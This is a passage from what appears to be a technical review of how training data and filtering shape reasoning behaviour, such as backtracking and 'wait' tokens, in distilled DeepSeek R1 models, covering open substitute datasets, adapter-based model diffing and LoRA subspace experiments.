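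A filter can have the same effect even if backtracking is unrelated to success on any given problem. Suppose the teacher writes 100 traces for easy problems and 100 for hard ones, and gets 90 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones right. It backtracks in 40% of the easy traces and 80% of the hard ones, whether or not they are correct, so 60% of all the traces contain backtracking. Among the 120 correct traces, 36 easy ones and 24 hard ones contain it, which is 50%. The filter lowers the rate because it removes more hard traces than easy ones. DeepSeek may have offset this by drawing more responses to hard problems, but it doesn't say whether it did.

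Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) provides data for replacing these invented rates with real ones. The company published two million responses by the finished R1 to problems in mathematics, code and science, including responses that its checks marked as wrong. It also published about 11,500 pairs in which one response to a problem passed and another failed. Comparing backtracking within these pairs would hold the problem constant. However, Prime Intellect stopped R1 at 12,000 tokens. Fewer than 5% of responses reached that limit, but most of those were wrong and had started repeating themselves, which could inflate a count of "wait" among the wrong responses.

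DeepSeek also filtered for readability, and this may have mattered more than it sounds. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* tried similar filters on R1's answers to mathematics problems, always training on 31,600 samples. These are the average scores of the resulting models:

| Filter | All tests | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 41.6% | 14.9% | 64.8% |
| Remove non-English answers | 41.1% | 14.2% | 63.1% |
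| Keep answers that GPT judged correct | 40.0% | 13.1% | 61.4% |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 38.0% | 5.7% | 64.5% |

Removing long paragraphs had almost no effect on the mathematics score but cut the code score by more than half. DeepSeek also filtered out long paragraphs but didn't give its threshold, and its data included code samples, so the effect on the R1-Distill models could have been quite different. The experiment measured only accuracy. Counting hesitation words in the same models' outputs would show whether any of these filters changes how a student model reasons.

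### How much the wrong training text costs

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* contains the best measurement so far of how much the missing data limits research in practice. Without DeepSeek's samples, the researchers had to train the adapters for the 7B Qwen pair on 50,000 traces from a different teacher, QwQ-32B. These traces contain less than a tenth as much text as DeepSeek's set.

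Even fine-tuning the full MLPs on these traces left a top-1 error of 8.5%, compared with 9.2% for the best adapter. So making the adapters sparse added less than one percentage point to the error, and the other 8.5 points must have another cause. The adapters and the fully fine-tuned MLPs also fell short of the distilled model by about the same amount on the reasoning tests. When the target was QwQ-32B, the model that had generated the traces, the accuracy gap nearly disappeared.

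*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* attributes the remaining gap in the 7B pair to the mismatched text. This is likely, but the 7B and 32B pairs also differ in model size, and the 32B adapters had twice as many features per layer and more than twice as many layers. The amount of text could matter as well as its source.

"Matched" also has a limited meaning here. Qwen hasn't published QwQ's training data, so the 32B adapters were trained on text that QwQ wrote. Researchers can get the equivalent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by sampling traces from the model. If adapters trained on those traces closed the gap, researchers could accurately describe how the two networks differ without DeepSeek's samples, but they would still need the samples to explain where the differences came from.

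### Open substitutes

Several groups have built their own training sets, mostly by having the finished R1 solve public problems. Zhang, Deng and colleagues collected the scores of models trained on them with SFT. The table shows the 32B models:

| Training set | Samples | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| AM | 1.4 million | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.7% | 96.2% |
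| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.0% | – |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.0% | 90.6% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.3% | 93.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.7% | 94.4% |

Outsiders can evidently match R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy with public data. About a thousand samples are enough to match it on MATH500, but not on AIME. Early results at 7B were worse. A model trained on 894,000 SYNTHETIC-1 samples scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. However, it started from a general chat model, while DeepSeek's started from a mathematics model. OpenThinker3-7B, the final model in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, has since beaten R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. It also started from a chat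 model, and it was trained on 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B, which was a better teacher than R1.

A shared base model matters more than a high score for studying what training does inside a model. AM is the only open dataset in the table whose model started from the same base as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Researchers could repeat the crosscoder or steering experiments on that base and the AM-trained model, then retrain without some of the AM samples and see which features disappear. If the same features appeared in DeepSeek's model, it would be reasonable to suspect that the same kinds of samples had produced them there.

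That would still be an argument by analogy, because two models can have equal scores and different habits. Datasets written by R1 differ in ways that could affect those habits. AM and SYNTHETIC-1 contain mostly shorter traces, while Light-R1 and Open-R1 have more long ones, probably because their problems are harder. A student trained on Light-R1 may therefore get more examples of backtracking than one trained on AM, even with the same teacher.

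### Training new students on known traces

Researchers can avoid the problem altogether by training a new model on traces they have. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the 1,000 R1 traces of s1K-1.1. They kept the model's weights fixed and added a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which changes each weight matrix only along a few directions. In their case it was a single direction:

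$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

The vector $a$ determines which inputs activate the change, and $b$ determines what it adds to the output. This adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but it recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond. The team could look up where each direction was most active in the text used to train it, which nobody outside DeepSeek can do for an R1-Distill model. One direction was consistently active on "Wait". The team acknowledge that a model trained on 800,000 samples has probably learned more than theirs.

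Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, used R1-Distill models as teachers. They mixed the weights of a reasoning model, $\theta_R$, with those of a chat model from the same family, $\theta_I$:

$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

The teacher is the reasoning model at λ = 0 and the chat model at λ = 1. They used six values of λ for each of three teacher pairs, based on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and a 4B Qwen3 reasoning model. All the teachers attempted the same 4,000 problems from MATH, and the team kept only those that a pair's teachers solved at every value of λ. All students of a pair learned from the same problems, and only the style of the solutions changed. As described earlier, the filter also reduced the share of problems at the hardest level from 30% to about 16%.

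The students were three small chat models with up to about one billion parameters, each with an adapter of 16 directions per weight matrix. As λ rises, a teacher abruptly stops writing a reasoning trace. The adapters trained before that point had a lot in common. To find the shared part, the team averaged the projections onto the directions of each adapter, $U_t$:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t U_t U_t^{\top}$$

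An eigenvector of $P$ with an eigenvalue of 1 lies fully inside every adapter's set of directions. The team kept the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.5, which gave a shared subspace of 5 to 8 directions. Adapters trained on teachers that had stopped producing reasoning largely lacked this subspace.

Removing the subspace from a λ = 0 student nearly eliminated words like "wait" and "recheck". The table gives the percentage that remained, averaged over the three students, along with the results of removing other parts of the adapter:

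| Part removed | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as teacher | Qwen3-4B as teacher | R1-Distill-Llama-8B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subspace | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Directions outside it | 68% | 51% | 118% |
| Strongest components | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Random directions | 29% | 4% | 24% |

The random directions are the most informative control. For the Qwen3 teacher, removing them worked about as well as removing the shared subspace, and for the Llama teacher it worked nearly as well in one of the three students. The team drew these directions from within the adapter's own changes and made them at least as large as the shared part, so they overlap with it. Where removing them works as well, the subspace may just contain most of what training added and have no special role in hesitation. The evidence for a more specific role is strongest for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For the Llama teacher, removing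 the subspace left clearly fewer hesitation words than removing the adapter's strongest components in only one student.

The effect on accuracy fits this interpretation. The untrained students averaged 26.9% on MATH500 problems. Training these small models on long solutions lowered their average to 13.9% and often left them stuck in repetition, and removing the subspace raised it to 24.7%. When the team added the subspace at double strength to students of the short-answer teachers, hesitation words appeared early in the responses, but the students finished only 13.5% of their responses with the 1.5B teacher's subspace and 0.1% with the other teachers' subspaces.

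Thinking is also hard to separate from length, since both fall as λ rises. Only the 1.5B pair offers a partial test. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, its solutions halved in length while the teacher still wrote a trace, and the adapters kept about 55% of the subspace. In the next step, the solutions shortened by a similar factor, but the teacher mostly stopped writing traces, and the adapters kept only 17% of the subspace they had at the start of that step. This suggests that the subspace isn't only about length, though the team chose this measure after seeing their other results.

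Kim and colleagues had every problem and trace, so they could rule out the possibility that the students differed because they were trained on different problems. But they trained the students only on correct solutions, so they couldn't measure the effect of this filter. The same teachers must also have produced wrong solutions to some of the 4,000 problems. Training a second set of students on those, and matching the problems wherever a teacher had produced both correct and wrong solutions, would show whether keeping only correct traces changes how much a student hesitates.
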